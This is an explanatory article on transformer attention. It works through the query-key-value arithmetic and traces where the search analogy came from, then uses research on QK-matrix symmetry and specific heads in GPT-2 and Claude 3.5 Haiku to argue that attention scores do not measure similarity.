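# Attention as Query-Key Matching: What the Search Analogy Explains and Where It Misleads

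## How attention works and why it is described as a search

Attention is the operation that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses to move information from one place in a text to another. For each place, the model computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, which determine how much that place draws on every other. Textbooks and lectures usually explain this computation as a search in which the current word supplies a request, the other words carry labels, and the word whose label fits best gets the most attention. This explanation easily leads to the belief that the weights show which words a model relied on for its prediction, which researchers have disputed for years. Judging that belief requires some knowledge of the arithmetic.

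### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words low ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) presented the first transformer, which translated between English and German with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

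The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes in information about the token's place in the sequence. Each vector had 512 numbers in the 2017 model and has 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. The numbers for each token start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to improve its predictions. A position is a place in the sequence together with the vector that the model keeps and updates there.

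That vector then goes through a stack of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers below, a running total that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, so any information the prediction needs must have reached that vector by then.

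Most transformer layers contain a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. No other part of a standard transformer moves information between positions, so earlier words can affect a prediction only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but not much more.

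Attention consists of attention heads that work in parallel within a layer, each with its own matrices and attention weights. The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer. The largest GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. It therefore has 9,216 separate numbers for how much it "attends" from one word to another, one for each head.

### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

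A head starts by multiplying the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at every position $i$ by three matrices, which training has fixed:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The results are that position's query, key and value. Each is much shorter than the vector it comes from, with 64 numbers in the 2017 model and 128 in GPT-3. The head uses each position's query to compute the output for that position, and its key and value when the position is a possible source for itself or for others.

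The head scores how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Its magnitude also grows with the length of either vector.

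The head then divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is how many numbers a query or key contains, to get the attention score. If those numbers were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product would have variance $d_k$, so its standard deviation would be 8 with 64 terms and about 11 with 128. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the standard deviation back to 1 for any $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this correction, large scores would make training signals nearly vanish in the next step.

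The next step is softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Softmax keeps the order of the scores but exaggerates the gaps between them, and scaling up the scores strengthens this effect. The tutorial *An Intuition for Attention* (2022) gives an example in which scores of 3, 2 and 1 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while scores of 30, 20 and 10 put more than 99.99 percent of the weight on the first item.

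For example, suppose a head with $d_k = 2$ has the query (2, 0) at the current position and can attend to three positions, with keys (1.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The first dot product is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0 = 3, and the other two are 1 and −1. Each is then divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 1.41.

| Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Attention score | $e$ to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
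| (1.5, 0) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.77 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.19 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

(The weights sum to 1 before rounding.) The third position gets a little weight despite its negative score, because $e$ to any power is positive. Each weight depends only on the differences between scores, so it measures how well a key matches the query relative to the other keys. The first weight is about 4.1 times the second because their scores differ by 1.41, and adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights. Scaling makes a difference even in this example, since the raw dot products would have given weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

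The head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the three values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum would be about (0.81, 0.23). Another matrix, $W_O$, maps this short vector to one the full length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at the position the query came from.

For a whole text at once, the queries, keys and values form the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the computation up to the weighted sum fits in one line:

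$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is a square table of the dot products between every query and every key, and softmax turns each row into weights. Models that generate text use a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those positions zero weight, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

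### Where the words come from

Nothing in the formula mentions searching. The vocabulary came from four papers in four years, and its parts changed their meaning on the way.

The idea of a search is the oldest part of the analogy. In 2014, neural translation systems typically compressed a source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one vector for every source word. Before each output word, a small neural network scored how well each source position matched the upcoming output. Softmax turned the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the source vectors helped determine the next word. The paper called the scoring network an alignment model, described the procedure as a "(soft-)search" through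 the sentence, and named the system RNNsearch. Trained on English-French sentence pairs of up to 50 words, RNNsearch scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against 17.82 for the same type of network without the search.

The network did not yet have separate keys and values, since it summed the same vectors it scored. But Bahdanau and colleagues already read the weights as evidence. They wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source vector for the next output word, and they printed the weights as grids to show which source words had counted more. In one grid, "European Economic Area" correctly lines up with "zone économique européenne" in reverse order. In another, the weights for the French article "l'" fall on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because a translator needs the noun to choose the article. This reading was easy to check in translation,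 because a bilingual person knows roughly which source word belongs to which target word.

The key appeared one month later, in nearly the opposite of its present role. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a neural network a memory in the form of a table whose rows were vectors. To retrieve something, the network produced a "key vector" and compared it with every row by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. The network then used softmax to turn the scores into weights and took a weighted sum of the rows. This key was the vector used to search, which people now call the query, and the score was by definition a measure of similarity. Graves and colleagues explained that the method was appealing because the network could retrieve a stored item by producing only an approximation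 of part of it.

The split between label and content came from question answering. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) built a system that answered questions about films. They divided each memory slot into a key, designed to match the question, and a value, designed to match the answer. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key held the film and the relation "directed by", and the value held "Ridley Scott". Someone who asks who directed *Blade Runner* knows the words in the key but not those in the value. A softmax over dot products gave each slot what Miller and colleagues called a relevance probability. With facts from a database, the split raised the share of correct answers from 78.5 to 93.9 percent over an older network with undivided slots. The gain was smaller with Wikipedia text, from 69.9 to 76.2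 percent. These keys were labels in the everyday sense, because people chose which words went into them.

Vaswani and colleagues kept the names query, key and value, but within a single text there is no outside question or table of facts. Queries, keys and values all come from the same residual-stream vectors, and only training determines what the three matrices extract. The 2017 paper cautiously describes each weight as the result of a "compatibility function of the query with the corresponding key". One side experiment gave some reason for this caution. When the researchers cut queries and keys from 64 numbers to 16, translation quality fell from 25.8 to 25.1 BLEU, which suggested to them that compatibility is hard to determine and that something more sophisticated than a dot product might work better. They were more hopeful about the weights, writing that attention "could yield more interpretable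 models". Their appendix shows heads that connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult", and two heads with sharply focused weights for "its" that seemed to identify what the pronoun refers to.

### What the search analogy gets right

Later explanations restore the full search analogy. In their widely read 2023 primer, *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, Lee and Trott call attention "a matchmaking service for words". In their account, each word has one checklist describing what it is looking for, the query, and another describing what it is, the key. In their example, "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" amounts to a request for a noun describing a male person. The key for "John" matches that request, so the network moves information from "John" to "his". Lee and Trott add that the network does this work, not the words themselves,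 and that the model in the example is imaginary.

Specialists describe attention in much the same way. A survey from August 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, describes keys as "labels or identifiers", says that the dot product measures "compatibility or similarity", and concludes that the model can thus weigh the importance of each input element. At MIT, Shen's lecture *Transformers* (2026) starts with an English-French dictionary in which "apple" returns "pomme", then moves to a soft look-up, which can blend several entries. *An Intuition for Attention* gives the example of looking up "fruit" in a table that has only "apple", "banana" and "chair", with the values 10, 5 and 2. No entry matches exactly, so the look-up returns a blend of the values, say 60 percent apple and 40 percent banana, which makes 8. *Lecture Transformer Architecture revise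 1* (2026) cautions that attention is a soft look-up table "only in spirit", since the model creates its keys and values as it runs, as continuous vectors.

The analogy is useful for teaching because two of its features are true of every head. The first is that matching is separate from the content returned, just as a library's catalogue entry is separate from the book it leads to. In a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention weights (their product, the QK matrix, is enough to compute any score), while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues call the two completely separable. If a head's value matrix were replaced and its input kept the same, every attention weight would stay the same while the output changed.

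Selection also depends on the input, as it does in a search. Older networks for text and images often used convolutions. As Chedid notes, these apply fixed coefficients to a set neighbourhood, so the word two places back is weighted the same way in every sentence. An attention head computes new weights for each text. A sentence from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) shows why this matters: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb must agree with "keys", four words back, but a rule that always used the nearest noun, "cabinet", would produce "is". A head whose weights depend on the words themselves can skip "cabinet" and find the subject equally well whether it is two words back or twenty.

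### From a good match to an explanation

If attention is a search, then its weights look like a record of what the search found, and it seems natural to read them as an account of the model's reasons. Few people write the inference out in full. Written out, it has five steps:

1. The attention score measures how similar or relevant a position is to what the query seeks.
2. A high attention weight therefore means a good match.
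3. The weight is the share of the head's output that comes from that position.
4. The position stands for the word written there.
5. What enters the head's output matters for the prediction.

Conclusion: the words with the highest attention weights are the words the model relied on.

People do reason this way. The first step is close to the wording of standard teaching material. Jurafsky and Martin describe a head's output as a sum in which the similarity of key and query weights each value, and *An Intuition for Attention* gives the rule that a greater dot product means two words are more similar in meaning. *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, makes a more limited claim. It recommends similarity-based scoring for tasks in which relevance to the query is known to correlate closely with similarity to it, which leaves open what happens in other tasks. The second step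 extends that reading from the score to the weight, which is the number people actually look at. The third seems to follow from the formula, which multiplies each value by its weight before adding it to the sum.

The last two steps usually go unstated. A chart of attention weights has words along its edges, so readers take the fourth step without noticing. The fifth goes from one head to the model's final output, which in a large model thousands of other heads and every later layer can also affect. The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. Some are claims about what a dot product measures, others are about what a vector deep inside the network contains, and the fifth is about cause and effect.

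Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The pronoun "it" needs a noun to refer to, so under the search analogy its query should match the keys of nouns for things or animals, here "chicken" and "road". Their diagram, simplified from a real transformer, shades these two words darkest. They call this result sensible because, at that point in the sentence, "it" could still refer to either.

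Suppose the model has processed the text up to "because it was too" and has to predict the next word. "Tired" would suit the chicken and "wide" would suit the road. Someone who accepts the five steps expects high weights on "chicken", "road" and perhaps "cross", the words a person would use to decide, and almost none on "the" or "because". If "road" gets much more weight than the other words and the model then predicts "wide", that person will say it did so because it interpreted "it" as the road. By the same reasoning, if most of the weight is on the opening "The", they must say that the model relied mainly on that article, even though a person wouldn't use it to decide.

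## Is an attention score a measure of similarity?

The first step of the argument is that an attention score measures how similar or relevant a position is to the query. In the simplest version of this claim, a larger dot product means that two words are closer in meaning. We can test that version with arithmetic alone.

Any ordinary measure of similarity has two properties that an attention score is not guaranteed to have. It is symmetric, so a cat resembles a lynx as much as the lynx resembles the cat, and it rates nothing as more similar to a thing than the thing itself. Cosine similarity, which Graves and colleagues used for their Neural Turing Machine, has both properties, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either order, and a vector's angle with itself is zero, which gives the maximum of 1.

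### The score as a single matrix

In terms of the residual-stream vectors at the querying position $i$ and the attended position $j$, the dot product of query and key is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ never changes which of two scores is larger, so the examples can do without it.

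An attention score is a bilinear form, an expression that turns two vectors into one number and is linear in each. If the QK matrix were the identity matrix, the form would be the ordinary dot product of the two residual-stream vectors. But Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) point out in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that the QK matrix need not define an inner product, which is a generalization of the dot product. An inner product must be symmetric and must give every nonzero vector a positive score with itself. A transformer's design imposes neither condition.

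A small example breaks both. Suppose residual-stream vectors have only two numbers, token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the head has the QK matrix

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying out gives these scores:

| Query from | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 |

A scores B at +1, while B scores A at −1. Each scores itself at 0, so A's score for B is higher than its score for itself. Language has plenty of uses for one-way relations like this. A head that serves verb agreement, for example, needs a high score from "are" to "keys" but has no need for one from "keys" to "are". (In a model that generates text, the mask lets only the later of two positions score the earlier one. The two directions therefore show up in different texts, one with A before B and one with B before A.)

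Symmetry alone would not make the score a measure of similarity. The matrix $-I$, which has −1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, is symmetric, but it turns the score into the negative of the dot product. The score of (1, 0) is then −1 with itself, 0 with the perpendicular vector (0, 1), and +1 with its opposite (−1, 0). In general, a token's vector gets a lower score with itself than with any other vector of the same length.

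An attention score also depends on the length of the key. For the query (1, 0), a key of length 1 that points the same way has a dot product of 1. A key of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees has a dot product of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it gets more attention despite pointing in a different direction. Any key at 60 degrees will outscore an aligned one if it is more than twice as long. Cosine similarity prevents this by dividing by both lengths, which Vaswani and colleagues' formula does not do. Most models rescale residual-stream vectors to a similar length before they enter an attention head, but $W_K$ can still produce long keys for some tokens and short ones for others.

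### Many queries and keys for one head

Elhage and colleagues show that one can compute all of a head's attention weights from the residual stream and the QK matrix "without referring to keys and queries". The same QK matrix can also be split into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in infinitely many ways. The algebra therefore gives little support to the search analogy, which treats a query as a request and a key as a label, each with its own content. The split does save computation. In the largest GPT-3, a head's QK matrix would contain about 151 million numbers, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain about 3 million, and Elhage and colleagues note that running a model with the full matrix would be horribly inefficient.

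To see why, take any invertible matrix $R$ with $d_k$ rows and columns. Replace $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_K$. Then

$$(RW_Q)^\top (R^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top R^\top (R^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Two heads can have different queries and keys but produce the same scores. The QK matrix from the example with A and B could come from a head that leaves the queries unchanged and rotates the keys. A's query and B's key would then both be (1, 0), which is A's own vector. The same matrix could also come from a head that rotates the queries and leaves the keys unchanged. A's query and B's key would then both be (0, 1), which is B's vector. If we read queries as requests, A's query would be a request for something like A in the first head and something like B in the second, even though the two heads behave identically.

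Even the angle between a query and a key depends on the split. The query (1, 0) and the key (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and their dot product is 1. If we multiply the second number of every query by 10 and divide the second number of every key by 10, the query is still (1, 0) and the key becomes (1, 0.1). The angle shrinks to about 6 degrees, while the dot product remains 1. Changing the split can change the angle, but not whether it is less than 90 degrees, because the sign of the dot product stays the same.

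Many current models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text, which complicates this. In effect, a head then has a different QK matrix for each distance between two positions, and fewer pairs of query and key matrices produce the same scores. At any given distance, the score is still a bilinear form.

### What training does to the QK matrix

Invented matrices may differ from those that training produces. Saponati and colleagues measured the symmetry of the QK matrices in dozens of published models. Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $M_s = \frac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$, which gives two tokens the same score in both directions, and a skew-symmetric part, $M_n = \frac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$, which gives them scores of equal size and opposite sign. The symmetry score compares the squared sizes of the two parts. It is 1 for a fully symmetric matrix,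 −1 for a fully skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The matrix from the example with A and B would get −1. The matrix $-I$ would get 1, even though it gives high scores to vectors that point in opposite directions, so a high symmetry score establishes only one of the two properties that similarity requires.

They also defined a directionality score, which compares the unusually large rows of the matrix with its unusually large columns. Columns correspond to the numbers in the attended position's vector, so a strongly negative score means that a few of those numbers disproportionately affect how much attention a position gets.

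The main comparison is between two ways of training. Google's BERT and its relatives learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA models and most of today's chatbots learn to predict the next token from the text before it. A selection of the results, as medians across each model's layers:

| Model | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | hidden words | 0.51 | −0.08 |
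| RoBERTa-large | hidden words | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | hidden words | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

(The formula as Saponati and colleagues print it contains a factor of 2 that would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2, not 1. Comparisons between models hold either way, but the absolute values are less certain.)

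Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes the QK matrix. When position $i$ draws on position $j$ for a prediction, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$, a table of every number in $x_i$ times every number in $x_j$. Swapping the two positions flips the table across its diagonal. In two-way training, $i$ can help predict $j$ and $j$ can help predict $i$, so training adds both versions of the table. The argument assumes they have about equal weight, which makes their sum roughly symmetric. In next-token training, the later position never helps predict the earlier one, so training adds only one version.

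The explanation of directionality starts with word order. Words that tend to come early in a text serve as context for other words more often than the reverse. Each time one does, the addition is greatest in the columns where its vector has its largest numbers, and those columns grow over time.

The explanation of symmetry is incomplete. BERT-style training hides only some of the words, usually 15 to 30 percent, and a pair of words contributes to the update in both directions only when both are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate that this applies to about a quarter of the updates. Their experiment provides better evidence. They trained the same 12-layer network with BERT-style and next-token training on each of three text collections. Symmetry and directionality started near zero. On all three collections, BERT-style training then produced the more symmetric matrices and next-token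 training the more directional ones.

The training task can't explain all the differences in symmetry among published models. ModernBERT is barely more symmetric than GPT-2 or LLaMA 2 13B. The symmetry scores closest to zero are those of LLaMA 3, Mistral and the largest LLaMA 2, where several heads share one key matrix. The two smaller LLaMA 2 models, which don't share keys, score 0.12 and 0.17. So network design may account for some of the difference.

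Directionality is the weaker of the two findings. The smallest BERT scores −0.79, which is more directional than GPT-2, and the results list LLaMA 3 8B twice, at −0.65 and 0.01. The finding also has a theoretical problem. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream and all the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change the model's behaviour. This rotation would leave the symmetry score unchanged, but it would change the sizes of rows and columns, and therefore the directionality score.

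Both scores also describe a whole layer, because Saponati and colleagues sum the QK matrices of all its heads. Two heads with opposite one-way relations would cancel out in the sum. The results are good evidence that next-token models do not, on the whole, compute symmetric attention scores, but they can't show what any single head computes.

### Similar patches early, dissimilar ones late

Similarity and attention are easier to compare in image models, because anyone can see whether two parts of a picture show the same thing. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes tokens. Researchers have often assumed that its attention groups similar patches and so picks out objects. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 16 models from six families.

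They used 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs from the rest. In each image they chose one patch on the odd object and one on the similar objects, and measured how the attention weights from each patch were divided among the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. If attention only grouped similar things, most of the weight would stay on the same kind of object in every layer. In most of the models, most of the weight was on the same kind of object in the early layers, but it gradually shifted towards the background and the other kind of object in later layers.

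A shift in weights could have several causes, so Pan and colleagues also examined the QK matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Applied to the QK matrix, it splits the score as well:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (x_i \cdot u_n)(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

Each part has a query direction $u_n$, a key direction $v_n$ and a strength $\sigma_n$. A position whose vector points along $u_n$ gives a high score to positions whose vectors point along $v_n$. The cosine between the two directions therefore shows what kind of match the part scores highly. If the cosine is 1, patches with a property attend to patches with the same property. If it is 0, they attend to patches with an unrelated property, and if it is −1, to patches with the opposite property. Both cosines are 0 in the example with A and B, and all are −1 for $-I$.

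The strength-weighted average of the cosines was high in early layers and lower in later ones, falling to 0 in the middle layers of some models. An average of 0 means that attention in those layers has no overall tendency towards similar patches. Individual parts may still join related directions, since parts that match like with like can offset parts that match opposites.

The exceptions seem to depend on what the models learned to do. The average rose again in the last layers of several models, including the DINO and DeiT families and a version of SimMIM trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Like this version of SimMIM, DINO learns without labels, while DeiT learns partly by imitating another model. When SimMIM was trained further to classify images, its attention to similar patches declined in the late layers, as in most classifiers. Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstructing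 a patch requires consistency with similar patches, whereas classifying an image requires information from different parts of the scene. The comparison between the two versions of SimMIM supports this hypothesis.

A patch might also attend to dissimilar patches because of where they are rather than what they show. For example, it could attend to whatever is two positions to its left. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this by splitting each patch's vector into an average over all patches and images, a part due to its position in the image, and a remainder due to its content. The method finds the position part by averaging the vectors at that position over many images. As a check, the researchers tried to predict a patch's position from the content part and did no better than chance.

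They applied the method to 5,000 images and two models, a standard classifier and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In both, interactions between content and content contributed most to the scores, followed by interactions between content and position. Position alone therefore doesn't explain where these models attend. Individual heads tended to specialise in one kind of interaction. Interactions between content and position are hard to describe as similarity, because they match what one patch shows with where another patch is, and these properties can't resemble each other in any ordinary sense.

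### Heads that attend to what does not fit

Researchers have analyzed several attention heads in language models that clearly violate the idea of similarity. Averages over layers do not show whether a model contains such heads.

*The self hating attention head* analyses the mildest case, a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small. The head groups words by meaning, as we would expect if the score measured similarity: "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "blue" and "green". But "dog" does not attend to itself or to other occurrences of "dog", and "red" does not attend to "RED" or "Red". The scores were highest for tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, not 1.

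Symmetry isn't the problem here, since the symmetric part of the QK matrix reproduces the whole pattern by itself. The explanation lies in that part's eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $p_n$, each with a number $\lambda_n$, its eigenvalue, and a token's score with itself is

$$x^\top M_s\, x = \sum_n \lambda_n (p_n \cdot x)^2$$

The squares are never negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower this score. Of the 64 eigenvalues the researchers computed, 33 were negative. Presumably "red" and "blue" agree along directions for colour in general, which have positive eigenvalues, and differ along directions that distinguish colours, which have negative ones. Two occurrences of "red" agree along both, so the negative eigenvalues would lower their score more than the score between "red" and "blue". When the researchers set the negative eigenvalues to zero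 or reversed their signs, tokens' scores for themselves rose and the grouping by category remained. They tested only the effect on the head's scores, not on GPT-2's predictions.

A head in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku departs much further from similarity. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found it with an interactive tool of that name, which shows where a head attends across many texts and which features contribute to its scores. The head mostly attends between names of places and people, but the obvious relation between them did not explain which names it matched. It attended from "Madrid" to the footballer Messi and not to Modrić, who, unlike Messi, had played for Real Madrid. In a list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one outside Europe.

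Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with four cities from the country and one from elsewhere. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A head that scored the cities at random would have done so about 20 percent of the time.

They traced this to the geometry of the queries and keys. For each country they took the head's query on the text "The country X", and for each city its key on "The city X is well known". From these they subtracted the average over all countries or cities, which leaves what is specific to each. They then compared directions:

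| Pair | Where | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Country and its own cities | residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country and its own cities | query and key | −0.47 |
| Country and other cities | query and key | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, France and Paris are somewhat similar. The head's two matrices reverse the relation, so that France's query points away from the key for Paris. The exact size of −0.47 depends on how the model splits its QK matrix, but the sign of each cosine doesn't. The foreign city scores about the same against France's query as any arbitrary city, and it gets the most attention because the French cities score lower. Luger and colleagues therefore call the mechanism same-set suppression.

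They warn that this is only part of what the head does. In ordinary text, some of its high weights had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one case, "Ivory" attended to an unrelated "a". The 98 percent figure applies to sentences written to bring out the effect.

In another study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a mismatch decided the model's answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they changed the colour to red it answered "No". They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour back to "banana". Concordance heads do so when the colour fits, and discordance heads when it doesn't. They then split the scores into contributions from pairs of features. Yellow together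 with banana raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and red together with banana did the reverse. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

They tested this on the question about a yellow banana by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the input these heads used to compute their queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to change the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several things have to fit for a statement to be right, while one clear mismatch makes it wrong.

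The same heads reacted in the same way to sums, such as whether 18 + 5 or 18 + 6 equals 23. As expected, the eigenvalues of their QK matrices tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, which makes the discordance heads a partial example of $-I$ in a real model.

Someone who takes a high weight from "red" to "banana" in a discordance head for a good match has the relation backwards, but is still right that "banana" mattered to the answer. So the failure of the argument's first step, its account of the score, doesn't by itself refute its conclusion about the word.

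### Similar after a projection

Defenders of the search analogy can reasonably reply that a search request is not a document, and nobody expects the two to be interchangeable. The analogy compares one position's query with another's key, not one word with another. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project the two residual-stream vectors into a smaller space, where the score is their dot product, a good measure of similarity for vectors of equal norm. In this sense, two positions with a high score are similar after a learned projection.

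The description "similar after a learned projection" fits every head, which is its weakness. It fits $-I$ too, because if $W_Q$ reverses every vector and $W_K$ leaves it unchanged, a token's query is identical to the key of its opposite. It also fits the discordance heads and the head that singles out foreign cities. Before the experiment, it would have been equally compatible with "France" attending to Paris, to Lima or to the word "cities". Once Luger and colleagues had worked out part of the projection, the query could be described as a request for cities outside France. That description does predict something, but the prediction comes from the measurements, not from the idea of similarity.

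The word "relevant", which the first step offers as an alternative to "similar", is even less specific. In *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, Mehta (2025) calls the vocabulary of searching "purely metaphorical" and derives a formula like that of attention from a table of how often words occur near one another. In Mehta's sample table, "bank" scores 6 with "loan" and 0 with itself. These scores are a sensible measure of association, since banks make loans, but a loan is not similar to a bank. Such a table is symmetric, and in Mehta's account separate queries and keys extend it to one-way relations. Mehta does not test any of this on a trained model, but the example shows that words can be relevant to each other without being similar, even before separate queries and keys are introduced.

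Some heads come close to measuring similarity in the full sense. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the same matrix, both positions go through the same projection, so the score is symmetric and no token scores itself below zero. A token can then score another token higher than itself only if the other token's projected vector is longer. Saponati and colleagues trained BERT-style networks that started with equal matrices. On Wikipedia, a 4-layer network needed 73 percent fewer passes through the text to reach the final performance of an ordinary one, and a 12-layer network needed 20 percent fewer. On a smaller collection of online comments, the 12-layer network gained nothing. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those that had started out random.

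Similarity between keys does affect the scores in every head. If two positions have nearly the same key, every query gives them nearly the same score, so the head attends to them almost equally. Because a key has far fewer dimensions than the vector it comes from, most of the ways two positions could differ have no effect on a head's scores. To predict where a head will attend, we therefore need to know which differences its projections preserve.

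## Which properties of two tokens produce a high score

An experiment can refute the claim that a head pairs one specific property with another. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups named such pairs in trained language models and tested some of them by changing the models' internals.

### The score as a sum over pairs

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that stands for an identifiable property, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If we know a model's features, we can write the residual-stream vector at position $i$ as

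$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + b + e_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(x_i)$ is how strongly the feature is active at position $i$, which is zero for most features. The bias $b$ is the same vector at every position, and the error $e_i$ is what the features do not capture. Researchers usually obtain the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network trained to rebuild residual-stream vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

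The score is linear in each of its two vectors, so we can put this sum in place of both and multiply out:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

The number $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the head and the two features, not on the text. If it is positive, positions with feature $a$ give higher scores to positions with feature $c$. The two features need not be the same or even related. Fifty active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

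Softmax raises $e$ to the power of the score, so contributions that add in the score multiply in the attention weight. If two earlier positions both match the current one on one property, but only one of them also matches on a second property that adds 1 to its score, that position gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other.

The terms with the bias can matter as well. A term that combines $b$ on the query side with a feature on the key side changes the score of every position with that feature, whatever the current token is. In the language of the search analogy, this is a preference that applies to every request. (Terms with $b$ on the key side add nearly the same amount to every position's score, so softmax all but cancels them.)

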